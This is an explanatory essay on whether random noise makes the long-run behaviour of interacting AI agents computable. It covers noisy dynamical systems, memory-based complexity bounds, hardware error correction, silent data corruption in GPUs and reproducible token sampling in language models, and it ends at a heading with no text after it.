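# Does noise make systems of interacting AI agents predictable?

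## When noise makes long-run behaviour computable

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that repeatedly reads messages or data, chooses an action and carries it out, with little human direction. Agents can also work in groups, trading, bargaining or handing one another tasks. A group may gradually develop behaviour that nobody programmed into any single agent, so the people who run or regulate the group want to know in advance how it will end up behaving.

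Computability theory, the mathematical study of which questions a mechanical procedure can answer, gives some reason to doubt that we can predict the long-run behaviour of interacting AI agents. A system with rich enough parts can carry out any computation, and no general method can predict the long-run behaviour of every such system. But a smaller body of theorems shows that, under certain conditions, small random disturbances (noise) destroy a system's ability to compute without limit and leave long-run statistics that an algorithm can work out. Groups of AI agents are subject to plenty of randomness, both internal and external. Whether it is the kind the theorems require depends on how noise interferes with a computation, which is easiest to see in a very small system.

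### A computer inside a moving point

A dynamical system has a set of possible states and a rule, f, that turns the present state into the next one. Starting from a state x, the system moves to f(x), then to f(f(x)), and so on. This sequence is its trajectory. The state could be the prices in a market or the text in the memories of a hundred agents. It could also be just a few numbers between 0 and 1, which are enough to simulate a computer.

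The computer here is a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised model in which a head moves along an endless tape of cells, reads and writes one symbol at a time, and follows a fixed table of instructions. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other. Bournez and Pouly (2018), in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation*, show how to encode a Turing machine in three numbers. One number records the machine's internal state. The other two hold the tape to the left and to the right of the head, with the symbols as binary digits, so a half-tape containing 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875 in decimal. The symbol nearest the head is 1 if the number is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. Doubling the number and subtracting that symbol removes it from the tape, so 0.6875 becomes 2 × 0.6875 − 1 = 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary. Adding a new symbol to the number and halving the result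 puts that symbol in front. Comparisons, additions and multiplications by constants are therefore enough, and each step of the dynamical system performs one step of the machine. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026) cites earlier work that needs only one number, in which a smooth map of a single interval emulates a universal machine.

The scheme is weakest at the far end of the tape. A cell twenty places from the head is stored in the twentieth binary digit, at a scale of about one millionth. In general, as Bournez and Pouly note, a precision of 2^−n corresponds to a tape of roughly n cells. Every time the head moves towards a distant cell, the doubling also enlarges any error there, until the head reads a wrong symbol. Writing the tape in base 4 with only the digits 0 and 2 is a partial remedy. It leaves a gap between the codes for the two symbols, so a slightly inexact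 test still reads the symbol nearest the head correctly, but the far end of the tape stays as fragile as before.

Once the system contains a universal machine, questions about the system can be as hard as questions about the machine. The best known of these is the halting problem, the question of whether a given machine, started on a given input, will ever stop. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. If the machine stops exactly when the moving point enters some region, then whether the trajectory ever enters that region is also undecidable.

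Computational irreducibility is related to undecidability but separate from it. Stephen Wolfram proposed the idea in his work on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. A system is computationally irreducible if no method finds its future state much faster than running the system step by step. Irreducibility concerns the state at a definite step, say the millionth, which anyone can find by running a million steps, whereas undecidability concerns questions without a time limit.

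If the machine's tape is finite, its long-run behaviour is decidable. A machine with s bits of memory has at most 2^s distinct states, so a deterministic run either stops within 2^s steps or returns to an earlier state and loops for ever. Running it for 2^s steps shows which, but this can take very long. With 100 bits, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^30 steps, or some 40 trillion years on a processor doing a billion steps a second. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input (growing no faster than some fixed power of it), however long the work takes. Complexity theorists believe that the hardest of these problems need exponential time, though nobody has proved this. The class stays the same even if the computer can make lucky guesses or use quantum hardware, so a limit on memory is unusually robust to changes in the kind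 of computer.

### One path, a long-run distribution, or every case

A forecaster might want to predict a single trajectory, meaning the exact state of the system at some later time. In chaotic systems, small errors in the starting state grow until such a forecast is worthless. The forecaster might instead want the long-run distribution (or invariant measure), which is the share of time the system spends in each state once it has settled. For example, weather records give a fair idea of the range of temperatures to expect in a particular week next spring, even though nobody can say today whether it will rain that Wednesday. A more demanding forecaster might want a method that works for every rule and every starting state, including those designed to defeat it. Worst-case hardness is the amount of computation needed to answer the hardest of these instances, as opposed to typical ones.

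Achieving one of these aims does little to show that the others can be achieved. The next toss of a fair coin is unpredictable, but the long-run distribution is trivial to compute. *How to lose at Monte Carlo* (2019) gives an example of the opposite. It studies the rule f(x) = ax(1 − x), a textbook model of population growth with one adjustable constant a, and finds values of a for which no algorithm can compute the system's typical long-run statistics. The system has no noise, and anyone can follow it for a thousand steps. Yet running it many times and counting outcomes, a method called Monte Carlo simulation, fails to give those statistics. Such values of a are rare for this rule, but in the paper's opinion they could become common in families of systems with more parameters and dimensions.

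Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that irreducibility does little to rule out forecasting, because Wolfram never defined it exactly and every way of defining it excludes prediction only by the strictest standards. If irreducibility amounts to the halting problem, no single algorithm can forecast all cases, but several algorithms might each handle a broad class of them. If it means that no rival method has a running time that grows more slowly as the task gets longer, it concerns only very long tasks, and a method that is worse in the limit may still be faster over short spans. His example is counting bacteria that double each generation. A program that adds them one at a time needs 2^n − 1 additions for n generations, but until about the tenth generation it is still faster than a clumsily written program whose running time grows more slowly. If irreducibility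 is instead tied to NP-hard problems, no fast exact method is known, but fast approximate methods are common.

He also draws on work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who merged neighbouring cells of irreducible automata into larger blocks and found that the resulting coarser patterns could follow a simple, predictable rule. He concludes that prediction comes in degrees, and the scores meteorologists use reflect this. On the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, a forecaster who predicts rain on ten days and is right on six scores 0.48 if she claims 60 per cent confidence each time and 0.66 if she claims 90 per cent.

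The argument shows that forecasts are not guaranteed to fail, but it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. One of his examples of blurring turns Rule 110, an automaton that Matthew Cook proved universal, into Rule 0, under which every cell goes white whatever came before. A forecast at that resolution is easy to make but gives almost no information. A coarse forecast is therefore worth having only if coarsening preserves the quantity that someone cares about, which depends on the details of the system. The noise theorems deal with one such quantity, the long-run distribution.

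### What the noise theorems prove

In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2018, first presented in 2012), Braverman, Grigo and Rojas add a small random displacement to every step. From state x the system moves to f(x) as before, then jumps to a random point near f(x). A number ε sets the size of the jump. Each jump is drawn afresh from a distribution that depends only on f(x), and the state does not record earlier jumps.

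Their Theorem A concerns only computability. Suppose that an algorithm can compute f to any precision, that the jump lands uniformly within distance ε of f(x), and that the state space is compact, which in ordinary finite-dimensional space means closed and bounded, like an interval with its endpoints. Then for almost every ε, an algorithm can compute to any precision all the ergodic measures of the noisy system, which are the long-run distributions that do not split into simpler ones. The same holds for any other noise with a computable probability density.

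The proof relies on there being only finitely many ergodic measures. The noise spreads the state over a ball of radius ε, so each ergodic measure must cover at least one such ball, and only finitely many separate balls fit into a compact space. On a circle of circumference 1 with ε = 0.1, for example, each measure covers a stretch of length at least 0.2, so there are at most five. The algorithm divides the space into ever smaller pieces until it has separated the regions that trap the system. Within each region, it searches through candidate distributions and discards those that would change after another step. For a countable set of values of ε, at which the number of regions changes, the proof does not guarantee that the algorithm will finish dividing the space.

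The condition that the noise has a density matters because noise without one can leave a computation intact. If the noise on the same circle shifts the point by exactly 0.01 forwards or backwards, it never changes the digits from the third decimal place on. A rule that reads its tape only from those digits therefore computes as if there were no noise, however large the shifts look. Noise with a density spreads the jump over a continuous range, which blurs every finer digit at once.

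Theorem B shows that if the noisy system has just one long-run distribution and f is quick to compute, an algorithm can find that distribution to within α in time polynomial in 1/α. The algorithm divides the space into small cells, estimates the chance of moving from each cell to each other cell, and solves the resulting table for the distribution that one more step leaves unchanged. Ten more binary digits of precision multiply 1/α by about a thousand, so high precision takes a lot of computing time. Theorem C gives a faster method for Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, and for other noise that is smooth in a similarly strong sense, provided that certain integrals involving f are also quick to compute. Below the scale of the noise, the time then grows only polynomially with the number of digits, because any intricate structure f may have lies at larger scales. At smaller scales the distribution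 is a blend of smooth bell curves, which a short list of coefficients describes well.

Both time bounds hide factors that depend on the system and on ε, and these can be enormous. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (Braverman, Rojas and Schneider, 2018) allows a settling time exponential in 1/ε². When ε is one millionth, this is a number with hundreds of billions of digits. It is an upper bound, and many systems settle far sooner, but the theorems do not guarantee that a system reaches its long-run distribution within a human lifetime.

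Ordinary computers work reliably despite noise. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas describe a computer with random-access memory as a robust physical system that is universal if it has unlimited storage. Their theorems do not cover such a machine, because a system that can reliably distinguish infinitely many memory contents under a fixed level of noise does not fit into a compact space. They conjecture that noise always removes non-computable behaviour from finite-dimensional systems.

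Other results, some older than the conjecture, qualify it without refuting it. Graça, Campagnolo and Buescu (2008) gave an example of a system that computes universally and robustly in a fixed number of dimensions, but it needs an unbounded domain. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (Cotler and Rezchikov, 2024) proves that a large class of chaotic systems, and all measure-preserving systems, cannot robustly simulate a universal machine, while other smooth finite-dimensional systems can. It also proves that any machine inside a structurally stable one-dimensional system has a decidable halting problem. However, structural stability concerns a small, lasting change to the rule. Fresh noise at every step is a harsher test, so a structurally stable system might still fail it.

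### Memory sets the size of the problem

A bound on computing power in terms of ε suits a point on an interval and little else. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, look for a quantity that makes sense for any system, and settle on memory. Write X_t for the state at time t. The memory of a noisy system is the largest amount of information, in bits, that it can carry from one time step to the next:

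M = sup over t and over distributions μ of I(X_t; X_{t+1}), where X_t has distribution μ.

Here I is Shannon's mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the present state reduces uncertainty about the next one. The term "sup" means the least upper bound, in effect the largest value. A system with N states has a memory of at most log₂ N bits. For a point on the unit interval with Gaussian noise, the memory grows like log(1/ε) as ε shrinks, because the noise makes positions less than about ε apart indistinguishable after one step.

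Noise of size one millionth leaves about a million distinguishable positions on the interval, which take about 20 bits to specify (log₂ of a million). A sharper bound in the paper by Braverman, Rojas and Schneider gives about 18. One gigabyte of computer storage, counted as 2^30 bytes, holds about 8.6 billion bits, so the interval is a very small system by comparison, even though its noise is finer than most laboratory instruments could detect.

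Braverman, Schneider and Rojas postulate that a closed physical system with memory M can perform only computations that need an amount of storage polynomial in M, even with unlimited time. They call this the space-bounded thesis. They also postulate, in the Simulation Assertion, that an outside computer can work out the system's long-run behaviour to n binary digits of precision using storage polynomial in M + log n. Their proved results are narrower. They prove that noise of the kind described above makes the ergodic measures of compact systems computable, including in infinite-dimensional compact spaces. For compact systems of fixed dimension with Gaussian noise and a well-behaved f, they also prove the storage bound. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs*, by the same three researchers, concedes that the general claim "can be easily falsified by an artificial construction" and defends it only for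 physically relevant systems. The claim can fail if the noise itself is hard to simulate, because then even a system with very little memory can be hard to simulate. The postulates also apply only to closed systems, so they do not cover a population of agents that regularly takes in outside information, such as the daily news.

The storage bound cannot be improved much, because a noisy system can still simulate a computer with limited memory. Braverman, Rojas and Schneider prove this by taking a machine with S possible configurations and cutting the unit interval into 2S² equal cells. Each cell in the left half stands for one configuration together with a count of the steps so far. The rule f sends every point of a cell to the exact centre of the cell for the next configuration. Noise then moves the point off centre, but almost never far enough to leave the cell, and the next application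 of f puts it back at the centre of a cell. If the machine outputs yes, the point passes through all S² cells of the right half before it starts again; if the machine outputs no or runs out of time, the point starts again at once. In the long run, the point therefore spends more than a third of its time in the right half when the answer is yes, and almost none when the answer is no. Even a rough computation of the long-run distribution is thus enough to answer any question that a machine of that size can settle. The difficulty does not depend on the abrupt steps in f, since a second version of the construction replaces them with steep smooth ones.

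So noise lowers the forecasting problem from undecidable to PSPACE in the memory M, and may not lower it further. This is a large gain in principle, but its practical value depends on M. With 20 bits, a complete table of the system has about a million states, which a laptop can handle. With 8.6 billion bits, the number of states has some 2.6 billion decimal digits, and the general method is unusable.

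A group of AI agents running on finitely many digital computers with fixed storage has finitely many possible states, so its long-run behaviour is computable in principle even without noise. A deterministic group must eventually repeat its states, while a random one is a finite Markov chain (a system whose next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state). An algorithm can compute the chain's long-run distributions using storage polynomial in the number of bits in the group's memory. Noise helps the forecaster only if it erases enough information to cut the effective memory far below the installed memory.

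### How noise erases a bit

The smallest case is a single bit that should keep its value, while at each step, independently, noise flips it with probability p. Write the two values as +1 and −1. After one step the bit agrees with its former value with probability 1 − p and disagrees with probability p, so its correlation with that value is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. The flips are independent, so the factors multiply, and if the bit was equally likely to start at either value, its correlation with that start after t steps is

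(1 − 2p)^t.

With p at one per cent, the correlation falls to a half in about 34 steps and to 0.13 in 100. After 500 steps it is around 0.00004, and guessing the bit's starting value from its current one is barely better than tossing a coin. With p at one in a million, the correlation takes nearly 350,000 steps to fall to a half. When p is one half, a single step erases all information about the starting value. When p is 1, no information is lost, because the bit flips at every step. Information is lost through uncertainty about whether a flip occurred, so frequent flips alone are not enough to erase it.

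*Characterization of the set of zero-noise limits measures of perturbed cellular automata* (2024) analyses a system of many cells. At each step, each cell keeps its symbol, except that with probability ε noise replaces it with one drawn from a fixed list of probabilities. For any ε above zero, the only long-run distribution is the one in which every cell independently follows that list, so the long-run forecast depends on the list and not on the starting pattern. If the listed probabilities are uncomputable, the long-run distribution is too, which is why theorems showing that noise makes long-run behaviour computable have to assume something about the noise.

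This kind of erasure can prevent even simple computations. Bournez and Pouly report that, under Gaussian and other common noise, analog neural networks with a compact state space cannot recognise all regular languages, which are patterns that each take only a fixed, finite amount of memory to recognise. One such pattern is "the input began with a 1". To recognise it after an input of any length, the network would have to retain one bit indefinitely.

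A high M does not guarantee that information lasts that long. The bit with a one per cent flip rate has a memory of about 0.92 bits by the definition above, because nearly all its information survives any single step, but after a few hundred steps almost no information about its initial value remains. For information to last, a disturbed record must be restored to its intended value before errors add up. In the interval construction, f does this by sending the point back to the centre of a cell, and in real computers error-correcting hardware does it.

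Information-erasing noise is noise that destroys the record of earlier states faster than the system restores it, so later states depend less and less on earlier ones. Four questions help decide whether a given source of noise erases information in this way.

1. Does it strike the state that carries the computation? The shifts of exactly 0.01 on the circle were large and frequent and never reached the digits that held the tape. Random delays between agents could be just as harmless to the text that the agents keep in storage.
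2. Is the disturbance left unrecorded? If a log lists every flip of the bit, anyone with the log can undo the flips and recover the starting value exactly. The log then belongs to the state of the system, and that larger state has lost nothing.
3. Is it fresh and independent? Suppose that chance decides only once, at the outset, whether the bit will flip at every step or at none. After any even number of steps the bit is back where it began, and the decay has gone.
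4. Does nothing restore the state? The noise theorems allow restoration, and it is what lets a working computer occupy whatever memory the noise leaves over. If restoration keeps pace with the damage and storage is plentiful, the forecaster faces nearly the same machine as before the noise arrived.

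## Digital hardware removes errors before they add up

AI agents run on chips, which are subject to physical noise. Heat disturbs the electrons in their circuits, cosmic rays strike memory cells, and transistors wear out. If uncorrected, these disturbances would gradually erase the agents' record of earlier states, and the noise theorems rely on that erasure. Engineers have spent decades preventing it at several levels, from single voltages to whole data centres.

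### Clean voltages and repaired bits

A digital circuit represents a bit as a voltage. In a circuit with a one-volt supply, each logic gate (a small circuit that computes a function such as "and" or "not") might treat any input below 0.3 volts as 0 and any input above 0.7 volts as 1. Its output stays within narrower limits, below 0.1 volts for a 0 and above 0.9 for a 1. Suppose one gate puts out 0.93 volts and interference on the wire lowers this to 0.78. The next gate still treats it as a 1. If that gate passes the bit on, it uses the power supply to produce a new voltage above 0.9, so the 0.15-volt loss doesn't carry over to later gates. The rule f in the interval construction removed errors in the same way, by returning the point to the centre of its cell.

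An analog circuit passes on the voltage, errors included. If each of 100 stages adds an independent error of about 0.05 volts, the total error is typically about 0.5 volts, or half the range. In the digital circuit, the same noise matters only when a single error exceeds the safety margin of 0.2 volts. For bell-shaped noise this happens about once in 30,000 readings, which is far too often for a computer, but doubling the margin to 0.4 volts reduces it to less than once in 10^15. However, wider margins need higher voltages, which use more electricity. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) points out that the energy needed to switch a gate rises with the square of the voltage.

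A particle strike or a worn cell can still flip a stored bit completely. The voltage is then perfectly clean but has the wrong value, and no gate can correct it. Error-correcting memory handles such flips by storing extra check bits. In a code that Richard Hamming published in 1950, four data bits occupy positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit word, and check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

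- Check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data 1, 0, 1, 1 become the word 0110011. If noise flips the sixth bit, the word becomes 0110001. When the memory controller reads the word, it counts the 1s in each group again. The group of check bit 1 still has two, but the group of check bit 2 now has three and the group of check bit 4 has one. The groups with odd counts are 2 and 4, and 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the flipped bit. The sum gives the right position because each position belongs to exactly those groups whose numbers add up to it. The controller then flips the bit back and discards the counts, which restores the data and erases the information about the disturbance.

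This code fails if two bits in the same word flip. If bits 6 and 7 both flip, only the group of check bit 1 fails, and the controller wrongly changes the correct bit in position 1. An eighth bit that covers the whole word lets the controller detect that two flips have occurred, but not locate them. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed 1,168 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, for 855 days in a University of Illinois supercomputer. The GPUs' memory has this kind of protection. It corrects single flips automatically, and the system doesn't log them. After a double flip, the hardware replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare one, and some models also stop any program that uses the bad address, so that the wrong value cannot spread. These measures limited the impact on programs 70.6 per cent of the time.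 The links between GPUs attach a checksum, a short number computed from the data, to each packet and send the packet again if the checksum doesn't match on arrival.

### Repair has to keep pace with the noise

Take a flip probability of one in a million per step, which is far worse than any working computer memory. By the formula for a single bit, the correlation of an unprotected bit with its starting value after a million steps is

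(1 − 2 × 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.14.

Hardware can keep three copies of the bit and reset all three to the majority value at every step. The vote fails only if at least two copies flip in the same step. Each of the three possible pairs flips together with probability 10^−12, so the vote fails about 3 times in 10^12 steps. After a million steps, the correlation has fallen by only about 6 millionths.

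The gain comes from voting at every step. If the three copies sit untouched for a million steps and the vote takes place only at the end, each copy has already decayed to a correlation of 0.14, and the vote raises this to just 0.20. With a vote at every step, extra copies have an enormous effect:

| Copies | Failures of the vote per step | Steps until the correlation is a half | Time at a billion steps a second |
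|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 10^6 | 3.5 × 10^5 | a third of a millisecond |
| 3 | 3 in 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^11 | two minutes |
| 5 | 1 in 10^17 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 1.1 years |
| 7 | 3.5 in 10^23 | 10^22 | about 310,000 years |

These figures assume that flips are independent and that the voting circuit never fails. In 1956, John von Neumann removed the second assumption by showing how to build reliable circuits even if every component, including those that take the votes, sometimes fails, provided that failures are rare enough.

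Full triplication takes a lot of extra computing, so large AI systems more often detect an error and go back to a point before it. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues run every operation in the training of a language model twice and compare the results. A mismatch shows that an error occurred, though not which result is wrong. By using idle time and calculations that training repeats anyway, they reduced the overhead to between 3 and 14 per cent on up to 32 GPUs.

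After an alarm or a crash, the system restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its whole state. A crash wipes the working memory, but the system loses only what it has added since the last save. If it receives the same inputs again, it returns to the path it was on. The main loss is time. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts it at 8 to 17 per cent of training time for a cluster of 16,384 GPUs that fails every three hours. An agent that saves its notes after each message would lose one message at most. Checkpoints don't help with an error that nobody noticed before the save, because the saved copy contains it.

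### The errors that get through

Memory errors are routine in large fleets of computers. A study of Google's servers, summarised by the data-storage blog StorageMojo, found a mean of 3,751 correctable errors per memory module per year. In a one-gigabyte module, each bit would average one error in about 2.3 million years, though in practice errors come in bursts from particular modules. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites a Huawei study of 15,000 AI processors that found a mean of 35 errors per device per month in an older generation of the processors' high-speed memory.

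Newer memory corrects many errors internally, but simpler error-correcting codes can fail when errors are clustered. *RangeGuard* reports that multi-bit errors got past the memory's internal protection every 18 hours in one GPU cluster. *Cerberus* (2026) reports that errors in current server memory typically stay within a small region but can affect up to 16 bits in a single access.

Text that agents keep on disc is also fairly safe from corruption. *Unix Tools* cites a six-month test in which the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or roughly one byte in 800 million.

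The circuits that calculate have fewer built-in checks than memory does. Engineers call an undetected wrong result from these circuits silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for older kinds of bit flip, but gives no time period for either figure.

Better estimates of the rate come from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, built a detector that checks calculations while language models train, and ran it for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three caused visible training failures. That is one incident in about 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs in which hardware failed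 every 2.78 hours. Silent corruption made up 1.4 per cent of those failures, which is also about one every eight days. The paper adds that Google sees such an event every one to two weeks. These figures count only detected errors, and Zheng, Wang and colleagues say that standard hardware tests miss more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs, so the true rates are probably higher. Silent corruption also returns with new hardware. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the failures that Meta's engineers had to resolve when they began training on AMD's chips.

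These errors differ greatly from the fresh, independent noise in the theorems. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues found recurred on the same GPUs, so lasting defects caused them. In one GPU, a single matrix unit miscalculated while other circuits in the same part of the chip gave correct answers. In another, a stored bit flipped and the error-correcting memory failed to detect it. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that errors depended on the type of calculation and the numbers involved. When they replayed the work that had triggered an alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. A quarter of the defects showed up before the GPUs entered service, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year. In simulated GPU faults, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that most bit-flip errors changed more than one bit.

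Errors this rare can erase very little information. Suppose that a machine with one gigabyte of memory suffers one unrepaired flip a week, at a random place and moment. The memory has 2^33 bits, and a week at a billion steps a second has about 2^49 steps, so 33 + 49 = 82 bits are enough to specify which bit flipped and when. The flip can therefore destroy at most 82 bits of information about the machine's past, out of 8.6 billion. A defective circuit can corrupt many more numbers, but if it always corrupts them in the same way, it adds little uncertainty.

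The system's exact path is much more sensitive to silent corruption. Lei and colleagues describe a training job on about 10,000 GPUs in which corruption caused a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that when faults were injected into the training of models with up to 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, the damage depended on which bit changed and at what stage. One wrong number in an agent's calculations could similarly change a decision and every exchange that follows. The system would then carry the changed state forward as reliably as the correct one. Silent corruption can therefore ruin a forecast of the path without making the long-run distribution easier to compute.

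Zheng and colleagues' method for finding defective GPUs shows how little noise healthy hardware has. They fix every random choice and the order of every sum, rerun part of a training job on other GPUs, and treat a difference of even one bit as a sign of a defect. Fixing the random choices and the order of sums changed the time per training step by less than 0.01 per cent.

### Language models on faulty chips

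Engineers may deliberately make future chips noisier, because running them at lower voltages saves so much energy. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang tested whether language models could work on such hardware. They simulated a chip that detects its own arithmetic errors and discards the affected results, which has the same effect as replacing some numbers with zeros. In the matrix multiplications that make up more than 99 per cent of a large model's arithmetic, each block of four numbers became zero with probability p. The simulation chose new blocks for every sequence of text. Over about 40,000 GPU-hours, the researchers trained thousands of models with 7.9 million to 930 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), at 17 values of p from 0 to 20 per cent.

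Models trained without faults broke down when faults appeared during use. At high enough fault rates, those trained on more data did worse than those trained on less. McCourt and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that ordinary models depend on a few unusually large weights, so a single fault in the wrong place can turn the output into nonsense. Models trained with faults lost almost no performance until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

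To measure the cost of this protection, they asked how large an ordinary, fault-free model would have to be to predict text equally well. Call that size η, and the size of the fault-trained model N. If a model with 100 million weights does as well under faults as a clean model with 60 million, then η/N is 0.6, and the remaining 40 per cent of the model is in effect the price of coping with errors. As the models grew, this ratio first fell and then rose again. The curve that fits the results is

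ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²,

where n is the logarithm of the model's size relative to a fixed reference size, and the constants depend on the fault rate. The squared term produces the recovery.

If the models resisted faults only by storing more and more copies, the useful share should shrink towards zero as they grow. The recovery suggests something closer to a "good" code in coding theory, in which redundancy takes up a fixed share at any size. McCourt and colleagues conjecture that suitably trained language models are formally fault-tolerant, meaning that below some threshold fault rate, η/N would stay above a positive constant however large the model became.

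The evidence for the conjecture is indirect. Nobody has yet found such a code inside the trained models, and the fitted curve cannot continue forever, because a faulty model would eventually be better than a clean one of the same size. Beyond a billion weights, the data are compatible with the ratio either levelling off or falling to zero. McCourt and colleagues estimate that a test at around 100 billion weights would take about 100 million GPU-hours. Their simulation also kept the rest of each model, including the output layer, free of faults.

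Even so, the results weaken the idea that cheaper, noisier chips would make AI agents easier to forecast. Training a model to predict text accurately despite hardware faults appears to teach it to correct some of the errors that the chip no longer removes. The agents' messages could still be stored in ordinary error-correcting memory.

### A finite machine can still be out of reach

Undecidability does not apply to real computers, because they have finite storage and the long-run behaviour of a finite machine is always decidable. However, decidability does not guarantee that the answer can be computed quickly.

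Suppose a trading agent tests each message it receives as a possible 256-bit key to an encrypted file, and sells everything it owns if a key fits. Each test takes a few kilobytes of memory and a tiny fraction of a second. Whether any message could make the agent sell is decidable, because there are only 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. But a billion computers that each tried a billion keys a second would need about 4 × 10^51 years to try them all, and nobody knows a much faster way for a good modern cipher. Better error correction or a closer look at the agent's program would not help a forecaster find the answer.

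Size alone doesn't make a machine hard to predict. A counter with 300 bits has more states than the observable universe has atoms, yet its value after any number of steps is easy to calculate. The difficulty is in the worst case, and complexity theory can't prove that one particular machine is hard, because it describes how much more computation a general method needs as machines get larger. The finite-machine objection therefore leaves us with a strong but unproved expectation that every general method is far too slow, instead of a proof that no general method exists.

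For a limited period and known inputs, a simpler method is to run a copy of the system. Digital restoration keeps the copy and the original on the same path. The forecast arrives in time only if the forecaster has faster hardware than the agents or finds a shortcut, and no shortcut saves much time in a computationally irreducible system.

Expandable storage weakens the finite-machine objection further. An operator can add discs, and an agent with a budget can rent cloud storage. If a machine with a fixed s bits of storage runs for 2^s steps without stopping, it must have repeated a state, so it will never stop. If the storage grows during the run, the machine may have entered new states instead, and the test no longer works. With no limit on growth, the machine is a universal computer and the halting problem applies. Matter and energy limit the growth, so whether a real machine stops is never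 strictly undecidable, but the forecaster may have no useful figure for s.

Hardware noise does not keep this growth small. In the table of copies and votes, every two extra copies multiply a bit's lifetime by about 300,000. A store that is a thousand times larger and has to last a thousand times longer has a million times as many chances to fail. Four extra copies of each bit more than make up for that, as long as the flips are independent.

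## Random sampling in language models can be replayed

Digital hardware removes almost all physical noise, but the agents' software adds randomness by design. Most language models produce text by drawing each word or part of a word at random from a list of possible continuations. An agent that receives the same request twice may therefore answer and act differently. A long run of many agents can contain millions of these draws, but they help a forecaster only if they erase information about earlier states.

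### How a model draws a token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The text it reads before producing the next token is its context. The model scores every token in the vocabulary by how well that token would continue the context. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a customer-support agent and an invented vocabulary of four tokens. "Look up the order" scores 2.5, "escalate the case" 1.35, "ask for clarification" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0.

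A formula called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability is spread. At T = 1, the four exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 19.13, gives the middle row of this table:

| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
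| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a number below 0.637 selects "look up", a number from 0.637 to 0.839 selects "escalate", and so on. The program appends the chosen token to the context, and the model computes scores for the next token. At temperature zero, most programs skip the draw and take the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

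The random number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by a starting number, the seed. Running the generator again with the same seed produces the same sequence.

### The drawn token becomes part of the record

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop. The agent's state S includes the user's goal, the conversation so far, stored notes, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. In each round, the software assembles a context from this state and the model generates an output Y. The software interprets the output as an action, such as a database query, carries it out and adds the result to the state. A single different token can therefore make two runs diverge. For example, if the agent escalates a case in one run and looks it up in the other, the two runs produce different messages.

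They write the output of round r in two ways:

Y_r ~ D(P(· | S_r)) and Y_r = D(P(· | S_r), R_r).

P stands for the model's probabilities given the state, D for the procedure that selects tokens, and R_r for the internal state of the generator. The first expression describes a random draw, while the second describes an ordinary function, which always returns the same output for the same inputs.

Hydari and Iqbal argue token by token that matched copies keep producing the same text. Two copies with the same context, weights and arithmetic compute the same probabilities. If their random number generators are in the same state, they also draw the same random number and so select the same token. Their contexts remain identical, so the argument applies again to the next token. Hydari and Iqbal also provide code that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, and gives both the same seed. On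 a matching software setup, the copies should sample identical text.

A flip in the one-bit example replaced the old value, but sampling adds a token to the end of the text and leaves the rest unchanged. Deleting that token recovers the old context, so sampling loses no information at any temperature. The draw in the middle row of the table adds about 1.4 bits of information about which branch the agent took.

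A forecaster who doesn't know the seed still can't predict which branch comes next. But this is uncertainty about the future, while the noise theorems require the system to lose information about its past. Sampling is not an unrecorded disturbance, because the token itself records the outcome even if nobody saved the seed. The seed also limits how much randomness a run can contain. With a 64-bit seed and fixed inputs, a system has at most 2^64 possible runs, however long they last, and each one is deterministic.

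### Rounding errors and other people's requests

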